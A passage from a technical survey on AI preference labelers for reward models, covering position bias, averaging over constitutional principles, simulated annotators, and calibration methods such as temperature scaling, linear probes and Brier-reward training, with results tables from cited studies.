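Reducing each reading to a winner is more drastic than clamping, and Wang and colleagues tested whether to do it before or after combining the two orders. Their judge could prefer either response or declare a tie. In one method, they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the verdicts, so that opposite winners became a tie. In the other, they averaged the two probability distributions and then took the most likely verdict. They also tested both methods with a continuous preference, based on the mean of the distribution, instead of a verdict.

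The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Method | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench squared error | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict in each order, then combine | 56.7% | 0.240 | 57.5% | 0.192 |
| Combine distributions, then verdict | 73.1% | 0.265 | 78.1% | 0.222 |
| Mean in each order, then combine | 73.2% | 0.207 | 78.2% | 0.144 |
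| Combine distributions, then mean | 73.2% | 0.222 | 78.1% | 0.155 |

Combining the distributions before choosing a winner raised accuracy by 16 points on RewardBench and 21 on MT-Bench. Combining them first can change the winner only where the two orders disagree, so the probabilities on those pairs must have contained useful information that was missing from the verdicts. If the whole MT-Bench gain came from pairs with opposite winners, the combined distributions must have picked the right response on at least 71% of them, compared with the 50% expected from a single verdict.

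The gain in accuracy came with a higher squared error, because the method outputs a definite winner even when the preferences from the two orders nearly cancel. Keeping a continuous preference gave the same accuracy and the lowest squared error. This favors training reward models on soft labels that retain the strength of the preference in each order.

GPT-4o gained at most one point from combining first, and its gain on RewardBench was 1.0 point without reasoning and 0.3 with it. It changes its preference less often than Llama-3.1-8B when the responses are swapped, and after reasoning its probabilities are so extreme that they contain little information about how strongly it prefers a response.

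In *HRLAIF* (2024), Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason about and then score both responses, once in each order. They averaged each response's two scores and trained the reward model only on which response scored higher, so a narrow win counted as much as a wide one. Averaging over order did not help when the labeler could not tell which answer was correct. Human evaluators found that the basic version of these labels was right on 78% of open questions but only 56% of math problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions.

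### Reasoning and consistency across orders

Reasoning can make verdicts less dependent on order. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 3 4B, a small open model that can answer with or without reasoning, on 1,000 samples from RewardBench. Its verdict stayed the same after the responses were swapped 83.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.3% with it. Nearly all the improvement came from math and coding problems, where consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, and difficult chat questions, where it rose from 72.8% to 80.0%. On ordinary chat it stayed at 95.3%. The model sampled its answers at random in both modes, so some verdicts probably changed by chance and not because of position bias.

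Wang and colleagues measured the size of the change instead of counting flips. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average absolute difference between the two orders was 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without it. The average squared difference was 0.083 with reasoning but only 0.037 without it. When the absolute and squared averages are almost equal, nearly every difference must be close to 0 or 1. With reasoning, GPT-4o's preference therefore reversed almost completely on about 8% of pairs and hardly changed on the rest. Without reasoning, it changed by smaller amounts on more pairs. The squared difference was higher with reasoning in every direct comparison that Wang and colleagues ran with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench.

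The two studies are compatible. Reasoning can reduce the number of pairs on which the labeler's preference flips when the responses are swapped, while pushing the probabilities in each order toward 0 or 1, so that the remaining flips go from near certainty in one response to near certainty in the other. Such a labeler needs swap averaging on fewer pairs, but on those pairs the average is close to 0.5 and gives little information about which response is better.

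Reasoning also multiplied the computation of Qwen 3 4B by 1.5 to 2.5. Labeling directly in both orders would take about as much, since it doubles the computation. Jayarao and colleagues did not test whether averaging the direct labels from both orders would be as accurate as labeling once with reasoning.

### Cheaper ways to handle order

The simplest alternative is to label each pair once, in a random order. As with randomly sampled rationales, the expected gradient is the same as when training on the average, in this case the average probability from both orders. This holds only if the probabilities are not modified. If the developer clamps the single probability, the expected label is the average of the two clamped probabilities instead of the clamped average, for example 0.525 instead of 0.6.

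The saved calls make it possible to label twice as many pairs, which is attractive when position bias is small and new pairs are easy to obtain. But with a labeler like PaLM 2 XS, position would determine more than half the labels, and the reward model would need many pairs to average out the noise.

A reward model scores each response separately, and its input doesn't include the order in which the labeler read the responses. It therefore cannot learn to prefer a position, and position bias in the labels mostly adds noise and reduces margins. The exception is when the order correlates with some property of the responses. If a stronger model always writes the response shown first, a labeler that favors the first position exaggerates the stronger model's advantage, and the reward model can learn to favor that model's style. Randomizing the order removes this correlation without requiring extra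 labels.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes randomizing the order of the responses for each call even though the measured position bias was small. The judge ranked five responses at a time, and a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% for a judge without position bias.

Randomizing the order is a weaker substitute for averaging over both orders when each pair gets several calls. DeepSeek-R1's developers collected four judgments per pair in random order. If each order is chosen independently with equal probability, about one pair in eight will have the same order in all four calls. Making two calls in each order would balance every pair with the same number of calls.

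Another option is to accept only verdicts that agree in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the others as ties, which for a reward model means a label of 0.5. Dropping those pairs instead would remove the training signal that the two responses should score about the same. It would also remove mainly close pairs and leave the most confident labels, which could encourage the superficial learning that *Secrets of RLHF* found in training on only the strongest preferences. Both calls would be wasted for every discarded pair, which would be 56% of pairs for PaLM 2 XS. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the probabilities on such pairs are often worth keeping.

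A developer using an open model may be able to skip the second call for pairs whose verdict seems unlikely to flip when the responses are reversed. *Will the Judge Flip?* used simple linear classifiers to predict flips from the judge's internal activations in one order. The classifiers did better than a baseline that used other information from the same call.

People sometimes confuse adding a swapped copy of each training pair with swap averaging. If the copy only restates a label of 0.7 for A over B as 0.3 for B over A, it adds nothing for an ordinary reward model, which scores each response separately, because both examples have the same loss. It can help a reward model that reads both responses together, since such a model can have its own position bias. If the developer instead queries the labeler again in the reversed order and trains on both labels separately, the total gradient is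 the same as for two copies of the pair labeled with their average.

Developers can also reduce the bias in the labeler itself. The survey on reward modeling describes a method that rewards the labeler during training both for being correct and for choosing the same response in both orders. Consistency alone would be a poor objective, since a labeler could be consistent by always choosing the longer response.

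*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats position bias as a calibration error within a group of pairs, such as those where a particular model's response comes first. Its method learns a correction from human preferences, so it can correct errors that are the same in both orders, which swap averaging cannot do. It can also take the position as an input, which lets it correct a label from one order without a second call to the labeler.

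## Sampling and averaging over principles

A label should depend on the principle, which defines what the labeler should prefer, but not on the order of the two responses. A constitution with several principles can therefore produce different labels for the same pair.

Bai and colleagues write that they "ensemble" over their sixteen principles. The word usually means combining several outputs for the same input, so it is easy to assume that their labeler judged each pair under all sixteen principles and that they averaged the results. In fact the labeler saw one randomly drawn principle per comparison, and no single label is an average over principles. The averaging happens later, when the reward model fits all 182,831 harmlessness labels with one set of weights. (The worked examples at the start of each prompt also had their own randomly drawn principles.)

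Bai and colleagues found that varying the principle across labels led to "notably more robust" reward-model behavior than using the same principle for every label. They describe the finding as qualitative, give no numbers and do not define robustness. They measured the effect of the number of principles only in the earlier stage, where a model revises its own answers. Using more principles did not raise the revised answers' harmlessness scores, although they believe it made the answers more diverse.

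The claim about robustness is still plausible. If the labeler uses only one principle and misreads it, the mistake can affect every label in the same direction, and the reward model will learn it. With sixteen principles, misreading one affects only about one label in sixteen.

### One principle per pair, or all of them

The costlier alternative is to label every pair under every principle and average the results. If $p_k$ is the label under principle $k$ and there are $K$ principles, the average is

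$$\bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k.$$

The training loss is linear in the label, so a single random draw gives the same expected gradient as this average (shown in the first section).

Suppose a constitution has four principles, and the labeler gives A a probability of 0.98 under three of them and 0.02 under the fourth. The average is 0.74, with a best-fitting margin of 1.05. A developer who draws one principle at random gets 0.98 three times out of four and 0.02 otherwise. The label's expected value is still 0.74, but its standard deviation is 0.42.

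As with swap averaging, the order of clamping and averaging matters. If the developer clamps each label to 40–60% before averaging, the four labels become 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which average to 0.55, and the margin falls to 0.20. Clamping the average instead gives 0.6 and a margin of 0.41, the same as if the labeler had preferred A under all four principles. If the developer draws only one principle per pair, they can only clamp that single label, so the expected label is 0.55.

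Averaging over every principle removes the noise that drawing a principle at random adds to each label, but it multiplies the number of labeler calls by $K$. Bai and colleagues would have needed 2.9 million calls instead of 182,831. Kundu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that averaging over all principles might produce better training data, but left the idea to future work because of the computation involved. At Lambert's 2026 price, 2.9 million labels would cost less than $30,000.

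The money might still be better spent on more pairs. Suppose a developer can afford $N$ labeler calls, and the reward model has to learn the average label for some kind of comparison. Let $V_b$ be the variance of $\bar p$ between pairs of that kind, and $V_w$ the typical variance between principles on one pair. The variance of the estimated average is then

$$\frac{V_b + V_w}{N} \quad\text{with one random principle on each of } N \text{ pairs,}$$

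$$\frac{K\,V_b}{N} \quad\text{with all } K \text{ principles on each of } N/K \text{ pairs.}$$

For the same number of calls, drawing one principle at random per pair is more precise than averaging over all $K$ principles unless $V_w$ exceeds $(K-1)V_b$. If three quarters of the principles give a probability of 0.98 and the rest give 0.02, $V_w$ is 0.173, and if $\bar p$ has a standard deviation of 0.2 between pairs, $V_b$ is 0.04. With sixteen principles and 1,600 calls, the standard error is then 0.012 for random draws on 1,600 pairs and 0.020 for full averages on 100 pairs. With four principles, full averages on 400 pairs are slightly better than random draws, with a standard error of 0.010. This calculation does not come from any of the papers, and it ignores the work of obtaining new pairs. Each new pair requires a prompt and two responses, so full averages become more attractive when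 suitable prompts are scarce.

An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some support for labeling more pairs. They trained Gemma-2-9B as a judge on persona-sampled votes from another model, with either ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs or one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. The best single-vote judge had an ECE of 0.088, compared with 0.097 for the best ten-vote judge. But they used reinforcement learning for the single-vote data and supervised training for the ten-vote data, so the training method may explain the difference. With another reward function, the single-vote judge had a worse ECE of 0.114.

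The stronger argument for the full average is that scoring a pair under every principle shows whether the principles disagree. In the example above, the average was 0.74 because the labeler's preference reversed under one principle. On another pair, the labeler might give 0.74 under all four. The reward model receives the same label in both cases, but a developer might want to rewrite the constitution only in the first. With a single label of 0.98, the developer cannot tell whether the labeler would have reversed its verdict under another principle.

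A developer can get most of this information from a sample. Labeling 1,000 pairs under all sixteen principles takes 16,000 calls, about 9% of the number Bai and colleagues made for their whole harmlessness dataset. The developer can then label each remaining pair under one randomly chosen principle.

### What the average is calibrated to

The developer obtained the average of 0.74 by counting instructions, and the count depends on how the developer wrote the list. The average is therefore not a forecast that 74% of people would prefer A, although it looks like one.

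If the developer adds a fifth principle to the four in the example and it nearly copies the dissenting one, the average falls from 0.74 to 0.60. If it nearly copies one of the other three, the average rises to 0.79. The responses and people's opinions of them stay the same, but the best-fitting margin is 0.39 in the first case and 1.31 in the second.

Some of the sixteen principles in Bai and colleagues' list are near-copies of each other. One contains the phrase "the most helpful, honest, and harmless", and another contains "most harmless, helpful, and honest". Six contain the phrase "less harmful". Three include a warning against preachy, accusatory or condemning replies, which Bai and colleagues introduced to discourage overreaction. Each principle is equally likely to be drawn, so the number of principles that include this warning determines how much weight the warning gets. Bai and colleagues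 describe their selection of principles as ad hoc and do not claim that it represents public opinion.

Disagreement among principles can also soften a label that should be confident. Two of the sixteen principles concern only the reply's manner, such as which response is more "thoughtful, respectful and cordial". If one reply to the wifi request politely gives working instructions for the break-in and the other curtly refuses, the labeler might prefer the instructions under those two principles and the refusal under the other fourteen. If it always assigns its choice a probability of 0.98, the average for the refusal is 0.86, and the best-fitting margin falls from 3.89 to 1.82. The developer presumably has no doubt that the refusal should win, so the lower label reflects the decision to give manners the same weight as safety.

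Removing redundant principles helps only partly. *C3AI* (2025) used exploratory graph analysis, a statistical method, to reduce a set of 58 Anthropic principles to 15, based on 300 conversations about harmlessness. Four of the 15 have names that begin with "Cultural Sensitivity". If a developer drew from the shorter list at random, those four would supply 27% of the labels. That weight may be reasonable, but a developer should choose it deliberately.

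A list of principles that comes from the public has a better claim to represent people, but averaging over it still may not reflect public opinion. In a public consultation by Anthropic (2023), participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, from which the company produced a constitution of 75 principles. Most statements had broad support, but the analysis identified two opinion groups. If a developer draws the 75 principles with equal probability, the label does not depend on how many people belong to each group or voted for each principle. Weighting the principles by votes would bring the average closer to public opinion about principles, but two people who endorse the same principle can still disagree about which response satisfies it.

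*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to derive principles from the views of many stakeholders, and notes that those views may be "redundant, conflicting, or overlapping". Whoever merges them into a list of principles also decides how often each concern appears, and therefore how strongly it affects an average over the list.

An average over principles does not automatically match either of the targets from the first section. It matches the population target only if the principles in the list favor each response in the same proportions as people do. For the answer-key target, a developer would have to state how to resolve conflicts between principles. A simple average resolves them by majority and lowers the label's confidence.

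### Errors that every principle shares

The same labeler is used with every principle, so its mistakes tend to recur across them. If it misclassifies a dangerous dose of a drug as safe, it may choose the response recommending that dose whether the principle mentions harm, ethics or the welfare of children. Averaging does not remove such a shared error, since the average of sixteen labels of 0.98 for the wrong response is also 0.98.

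A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit of averaging runs out. If the error in each label has variance $s^2$ and the errors under any two principles have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If the correlation between principles is 0.5, averaging over sixteen of them reduces the variance to 0.53 of its original value, about the same reduction as two independent principles would give. Adding more principles cannot bring it below 0.5 of that value. Principles that nearly duplicate each other raise the correlation and reduce the benefit further.

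Position bias is one of the errors that can remain after averaging over principles. If the labeler favors the first response under every principle, the developer still has to run each comparison in both orders, which brings a full average over sixteen principles to 32 calls per pair. If the developer instead samples one principle per pair, they can also randomize the response order without adding calls.

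### A single general principle

Kundu and colleagues asked whether a constitution could consist of one broad instruction, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They wrote nine versions of this instruction and drew one at random for each comparison, which they expected would make the reward model more robust. They did not test the nine versions against a single fixed wording.

The nine versions differ in what the labeler has to judge, as well as in phrasing. Two are about what a person who cares about humanity or human welfare would prefer, three are about which response poses less threat or risk to humanity, and four are about the goals, preferences or desires that the AI expresses. On the wifi request, a labeler may have little reason to prefer either reply when asked about existential risk, but a clear reason to prefer one when asked about avoiding any harm. Some of the disagreement within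 this one principle therefore comes from these differences in what is judged.

The labeler, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, gave soft labels to pairs of responses to 97,706 prompts. A language model wrote the prompts, which tested for traits such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation.

When Kundu and colleagues mixed these comparisons with an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness, they converted the AI labels to hard ones because the human labels were also binary. The random draw then averages binary verdicts instead of probabilities. If the labeler gives A 0.6 under all nine wordings, the expected soft label is 0.6, but the hard label is 1 every time. The averaged hard labels reflect uncertainty only when some wordings reverse the verdict.

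The clearest test of the general principle kept the prompts and responses fixed and changed only the principles. One reward model learned from labels based on specific principles, with four versions for each of five unwanted traits, and the other from labels based on the general principle. The two performed almost equally well on some of the nine evaluation sets. The general principle did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, where its reward model chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. The general principle was effective only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

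The largest reward model trained on the general principle and a wider range of prompts also performed well on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful response, beating a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues did not report the calibration of the AI-generated labels, and comparisons on which crowdworkers all agreed would reveal little about calibration on contested pairs.

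They also warn that the labeler's interpretation of what is good for humanity will be "culture-bound" and presumably depends on the pretraining data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that this may favor perspectives better represented in the data, in ways that are hard to detect before deployment. The labeler applies the same interpretation to all nine wordings, so averaging over them cannot remove such a bias.

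A developer with only one principle can paraphrase it, prompt the labeler to judge as different personas, or sample repeatedly with the same prompt. These methods measure different kinds of uncertainty. Paraphrases show whether the verdict depends on wording. Personas show how the labeler predicts people would differ, which is closer to the population target if those predictions are accurate. Repeated samples show only how much the labeler's output varies.

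Repeated sampling did little to improve calibration in Li and colleagues' tests. Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.129 using token probabilities, 0.140 using votes over ten sampled rationales, and 0.137 using votes over thirty. For Qwen-2.5-7B, thirty votes were slightly better than token probabilities (0.208 against 0.210), but ten votes were worse.

### Simulated annotators

Varying the prompt has produced larger improvements. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) gave a judge five examples of one annotator's preferences before asking it to compare a new pair. They repeated this with examples from four other annotators and averaged the five probabilities. They call the method "simulated annotators".

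The table shows their results for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and on summaries. The last three rows average over five prompts but differ in where the preferences in the examples come from.

| Method | AlpacaEval accuracy | AlpacaEval ECE | Summaries accuracy | Summaries ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 72.4% | 0.217 | 76.0% | 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 72.4% | 0.215 | 76.0% | 0.194 |
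| Random preferences in the examples | 72.0% | 0.113 | 77.9% | 0.079 |
| Majority preferences in the examples | 73.0% | 0.106 | 78.3% | 0.062 |
| Individual annotators' preferences | 73.4% | 0.095 | 78.8% | 0.039 |

Simulated annotators improved calibration much more than accuracy. On AlpacaEval, they cut ECE by more than half and raised accuracy by one percentage point. Weaker judges gained on both measures. Mistral-7B's ECE on AlpacaEval fell from 0.374 to 0.075, and its accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.4%.

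The examples in the random-preferences row contain no information about what anyone prefers, yet they produced about 85% of the reduction in ECE on AlpacaEval and 75% on summaries. Most of the improvement therefore did not require simulating real people. Averaging over different prompts may have caused it, but contradictory examples may also have made the judge less confident within each prompt. A test with one set of examples and no averaging would help separate these explanations.

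Jung and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority of the human annotators, and excluded ties. The confidence is therefore an estimate of how likely the verdict is to match the majority, not of the share of the population that would agree with it.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, retested the method on several open models. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 corresponding to chance. The table compares token probability, a single prompt based on one random annotator, and the average over five simulated annotators. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Chatbot Arena contains preferences from open-ended conversations.

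| Judge and dataset | Token probability | One annotator | Five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, HH-RLHF | 0.551 | 0.637 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HH-RLHF | 0.554 | 0.637 | 0.647 |
| Mistral-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.526 | 0.620 | 0.600 |
| Llama3-70B, Chatbot Arena | 0.746 | 0.734 | 0.735 |

On HH-RLHF, the dataset closest to constitutional AI, including a single annotator's preferences in the prompt produced most of the gain. Averaging over five annotators added little for the two larger models and worsened results for Mistral-7B. On Chatbot Arena, neither method improved on token probability for Llama3-70B.

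AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the large reductions in ECE. But they show that an average over simulated annotators can be a poor guide to which labels to trust more. Jin and colleagues found that, with Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, selecting pairs with higher average confidence did not always raise agreement with people.

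## Fitting the labeler's probabilities to human judgments

Averaging over orders, principles or simulated annotators changes a label but does not show how often people agree with it. A developer who has collected some human judgments can measure the labeler's errors and correct them. The simplest corrections adjust the finished label and need few or no human judgments, while the most demanding ones retrain the labeler on tens of thousands of votes.

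### Removing a preference for one answer

Some labelers give "A" a higher probability than "B" whatever the responses contain. Two corrections estimate this preference without human labels. Contextual calibration puts a placeholder such as "N/A" where the responses would go and reads the labeler's probability of "A". Batch calibration averages the labeler's probability of "A" over many real pairs. If $b$ is either estimate, the corrected label $p'$ satisfies

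$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

With $b = 0.6$, the correction lowers a label of 0.7 to 0.61 but a label of 0.98 only to 0.97, so it does almost nothing to reduce overconfidence.

Batch calibration assumes that response A is better in about half the pairs. This assumption is safe if the developer randomly chooses which response is A, but if a stronger model wrote every response A, the correction would remove part of that model's real advantage. Labeling each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels the same constant without this assumption, but requires twice as many labeler calls.

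### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which the first section introduced, corrects overconfidence by dividing every label's log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$p_T = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 moves every label toward 0.5. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest average log loss on a set of human-labeled pairs. One human vote per pair is enough, as the example of the ten annotators showed.

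Suppose a labeler assigns its preferred response a probability of 0.90 on half the pairs and 0.99 on the other half, and people agree with it on 70% of the first group and 85% of the second. A temperature of 2.63 changes these probabilities to 0.70 and 0.85. The best-fitting margins fall from 2.20 and 4.60 to 0.84 and 1.75.

Now suppose the labeler reasons first, reaches the same verdicts, and gives its choice a probability of 0.98 on every pair. People agree with it on 77.5% of all pairs, so the best temperature is 3.15 and every label becomes 0.775. The ECE is zero, but the labels no longer show that people agree with the labeler more often on the second group. No temperature can restore that difference, because rescaling equal probabilities by the same temperature leaves them equal.

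If a small difference between labels remains, temperature scaling can widen it. At a temperature of 4, labels of 0.99 and 0.9999 become 0.76 and 0.91. This helps only if people agree with the labeler more often on pairs labeled 0.9999 than on pairs labeled 0.99, since temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels. Jin and colleagues found that agreement with GPT-4's verdicts did not always rise with its confidence, whether they measured confidence with token probabilities or simulated annotators. On HH-RLHF, where token probabilities barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones, a calibrated label would have to stay close to the labeler's overall accuracy on nearly every pair.

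To fix this, they learn a better ordering from human judgments. They prompt the judge with many different sets of example preferences and feed the resulting probabilities into a small neural network. They train the network on about 3,000 examples per dataset to give higher confidence to verdicts that match the human's. On HH-RLHF, this raised AUROC from 0.551 to 0.695 for Llama3-70B and from 0.554 to 0.713 for Qwen2.5-72B. The network learns only to rank verdicts, so a developer would still have to convert its output into a calibrated probability. The method also requires 155 judge calls per pair, one for every non-empty subset of five examples from each of five annotators.

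### Linear probes

Reasoning removes most of the doubt from the answer token, but some of it may remain in the labeler's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried to recover it with linear probes, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of activations. They trained the probes on activations at the last token to predict the probability that the judge's verdict was right, learning the weights by minimizing the Brier score. Activations from the middle layers gave the best calibration. If the probe gives a verdict a probability $c$ of being right, the label is $c$ when the verdict is A and $1-c$ when it is B.

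The judge itself needs no further training and only one run per pair. The researchers also prompted the judge to express its uncertainty in words before the verdict, so the probe may have partly detected hedging in the text.

They trained and tested the probes on separate parts of a collection that includes 10,200 human preference pairs and 12,700 pairs with a checkable answer. They also tested the probes on two benchmarks that were not used in training. Each cell in the table gives the ECE of the judge's stated confidence, followed by the probe's ECE. J1 Llama 8B is a version of Llama 8B trained for judging.

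| Judge | Human preferences | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 → 0.093 | 0.188 → 0.119 | 0.038 → 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 → 0.047 | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.045 → 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 → 0.077 | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.027 → 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.188 → 0.066 | 0.263 → 0.135 | 0.007 → 0.190 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.223 → 0.171 | 0.127 → 0.126 | 0.019 → 0.192 |

On human preferences, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence for every judge in the table. Majority voting over ten runs did slightly better than the probe for Qwen 32B, with an ECE of 0.065, but took about ten times as much computation.

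On RewardBench, the probes made calibration worse for all five judges. The judges are right more often there than on the training pairs, and the probes' confidence did not rise enough to match. Radharapu and colleagues argue that this underconfidence is useful in settings like medicine, where confident errors are harmful. In preference labels, it has the same drawback as a tight clamp because it gives clear preferences small margins.

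A well-calibrated probe can also be poor at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 for Qwen 32B but only 0.52 for Llama 8B, hardly better than chance. The drop in ECE for Llama 8B therefore probably came from lower confidence on most pairs, which temperature scaling could also have produced.

Probes require access to the model's activations, which rules out closed models. Developers may also need a new probe whenever they retrain the labeler.

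### Training the labeler to state vote shares

Li and colleagues trained the labeler itself, teaching Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B to state the share of votes a response would receive. They used the two designs from the previous section, with either ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs or one vote on each of 50,000.

With ten votes per pair, the model learned by supervised training to write the vote share as text. With one vote per pair, it learned by reinforcement learning. It stated a probability $p$ that A was better and received a reward that depended on the vote $y$, which was 1 for A and 0 for B. The researchers tried two rewards:

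$$R_{\text{Brier}} = 1-(p-y)^2, \qquad R_{\log} = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Limiting $p$ to between 0.001 and 0.999 when computing the logarithmic reward kept the reward finite. A reply without a readable probability received the lowest possible reward.

A single vote is always 0 or 1, so it may seem that these rewards should teach the model to state extreme probabilities. They do not, because both are proper scoring rules: like the pretraining loss in the second section, they favor the true probability on average. If a share $q$ of people prefer A, the expected Brier reward is

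$$q\bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr] + (1-q)\bigl[1-p^2\bigr] = 1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $p$, and it is smallest when $p = q$. When $q = 0.7$, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 0.7 and 0.71 for stating 0.98. The logarithmic reward is the negative of the cross-entropy loss from the first section, so its average is also highest at $p = q$.

The logarithmic reward penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier reward does. If the model assigns A a probability of 0.98 and the vote goes to B, the Brier reward is 0.04, compared with 0.75 for a probability of 0.5. The logarithmic reward is −3.91, compared with −0.69. Li and colleagues suspect that the logarithmic reward's large penalties made training less stable.

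The table shows their results on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each. The squared error is the mean squared distance between the label and the vote share, and agreement is measured against the majority vote.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
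| Contextual calibration | 0.138 | 77.5% | 0.160 | 0.155 | 76.3% | 0.189 |
| Batch calibration | 0.115 | 81.0% | 0.126 | 0.180 | 74.0% | 0.213 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 77.7% | 0.118 | 0.182 | 67.2% | 0.185 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 | 0.157 | 72.4% | 0.169 |
| Supervised training | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
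| Supervised, with reasoning | 0.103 | 82.1% | 0.111 | 0.103 | 81.2% | 0.110 |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.147 |

Retraining the whole model on 50,000 votes with the Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both models. Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, achieved 81% of retraining's reduction in squared error for Gemma and 68% for Qwen. Retraining has a clearer advantage in agreement, which temperature scaling cannot improve.

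Correcting for the labeler's preference between the two answers helped little. Batch calibration changed almost nothing, while contextual calibration helped Qwen and hurt Gemma. A labeler's preference between two placeholders may poorly predict its preference between two real responses.

Stated probabilities improved on every measure when the model reasoned first. After supervised training, however, reasoning lowered the squared error for Qwen but raised it for Gemma.

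For Gemma, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than the Brier reward, 0.083 against 0.088. Li and colleagues computed ECE against the majority vote and left out ties, so this does not show that its labels were closer to the vote shares. If every pair has seven votes for A and three for B, a judge that always states 0.7 for A matches the vote share perfectly but has an ECE of 0.30 by this method. Squared error is the better measure for the population target.

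The best squared error, 0.076, still corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Ten votes only estimate the true share, but the resulting noise can contribute at most 0.025 to the squared error, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

The number of different pairs seems to matter even when the reward stays the same. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and it did worse than with 50,000 pairs with one vote each.

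### Whose votes were they?

The main weakness of this experiment is that the votes in the table came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, not people. For each vote, Gemini was assigned one of seven personas. The "everyday user" had four times the weight of the others, which included a safety advocate and a "concision champion". The vote shares therefore measure how much Gemini's judgments vary with its instructions, which may differ greatly from how much people disagree. Gemma's rise from 80.7% to 87.1% agreement shows mainly that it learned to imitate Gemini's judgments.

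Li and colleagues also ran two tests against human labels. The first used PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs that three human experts each judged. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the expert majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. The comparison does not include Gemma or Qwen before training, so it cannot show how much the training helped. Agreement also does not measure calibration, although the three votes per pair would have allowed a rough test of it.

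The second test comes closer to measuring calibration. On 900 prompts, human voters preferred the older of two Gemma models 43.4% of the time. Li and colleagues report that trained versions of Qwen predicted this rate better than the untrained model did, but the closest prediction was 36.6%. If that figure is an average of the labels, the labels' ECE against the human votes must be at least 0.068, because ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between the average label and the actual rate.

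The claim that this training calibrates labels to human judgments therefore remains largely untested. The method doesn't depend on Gemini, and a developer could apply the Brier reward to single human votes without changing anything else.

### From one task to another

A correction fitted on one task may fail on the next because the labeler's accuracy changes. For example, if a labeler always gives its choice a probability of 0.98 but agrees with people on only 78% of summary pairs, it needs a temperature of 3.07, which turns every label into 0.78. On harmlessness pairs, where it agrees with people 70% of the time, the same temperature reduces the error from 0.28 to 0.08. But on an easy task where it agrees with people 95% of the time, the correction increases the error from 0.03 to 0.17. The probes' failure on RewardBench follows the same pattern.

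Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such transfers. They asked thirteen judges for the probability that a single answer was correct, on eight tasks that included mathematics, coding, summarization and reading comprehension. They fitted each correction on 24 items from one task and tested it on 24 items from another. For comparison, they fitted corrections on 16 items from the new task. Besides temperature scaling, they tested Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted constant and adds another.

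The table shows the results for the eight judges in the main experiment, all small open models. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement.

| Correction | Data used for fitting | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 items from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
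| Platt | one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 items from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

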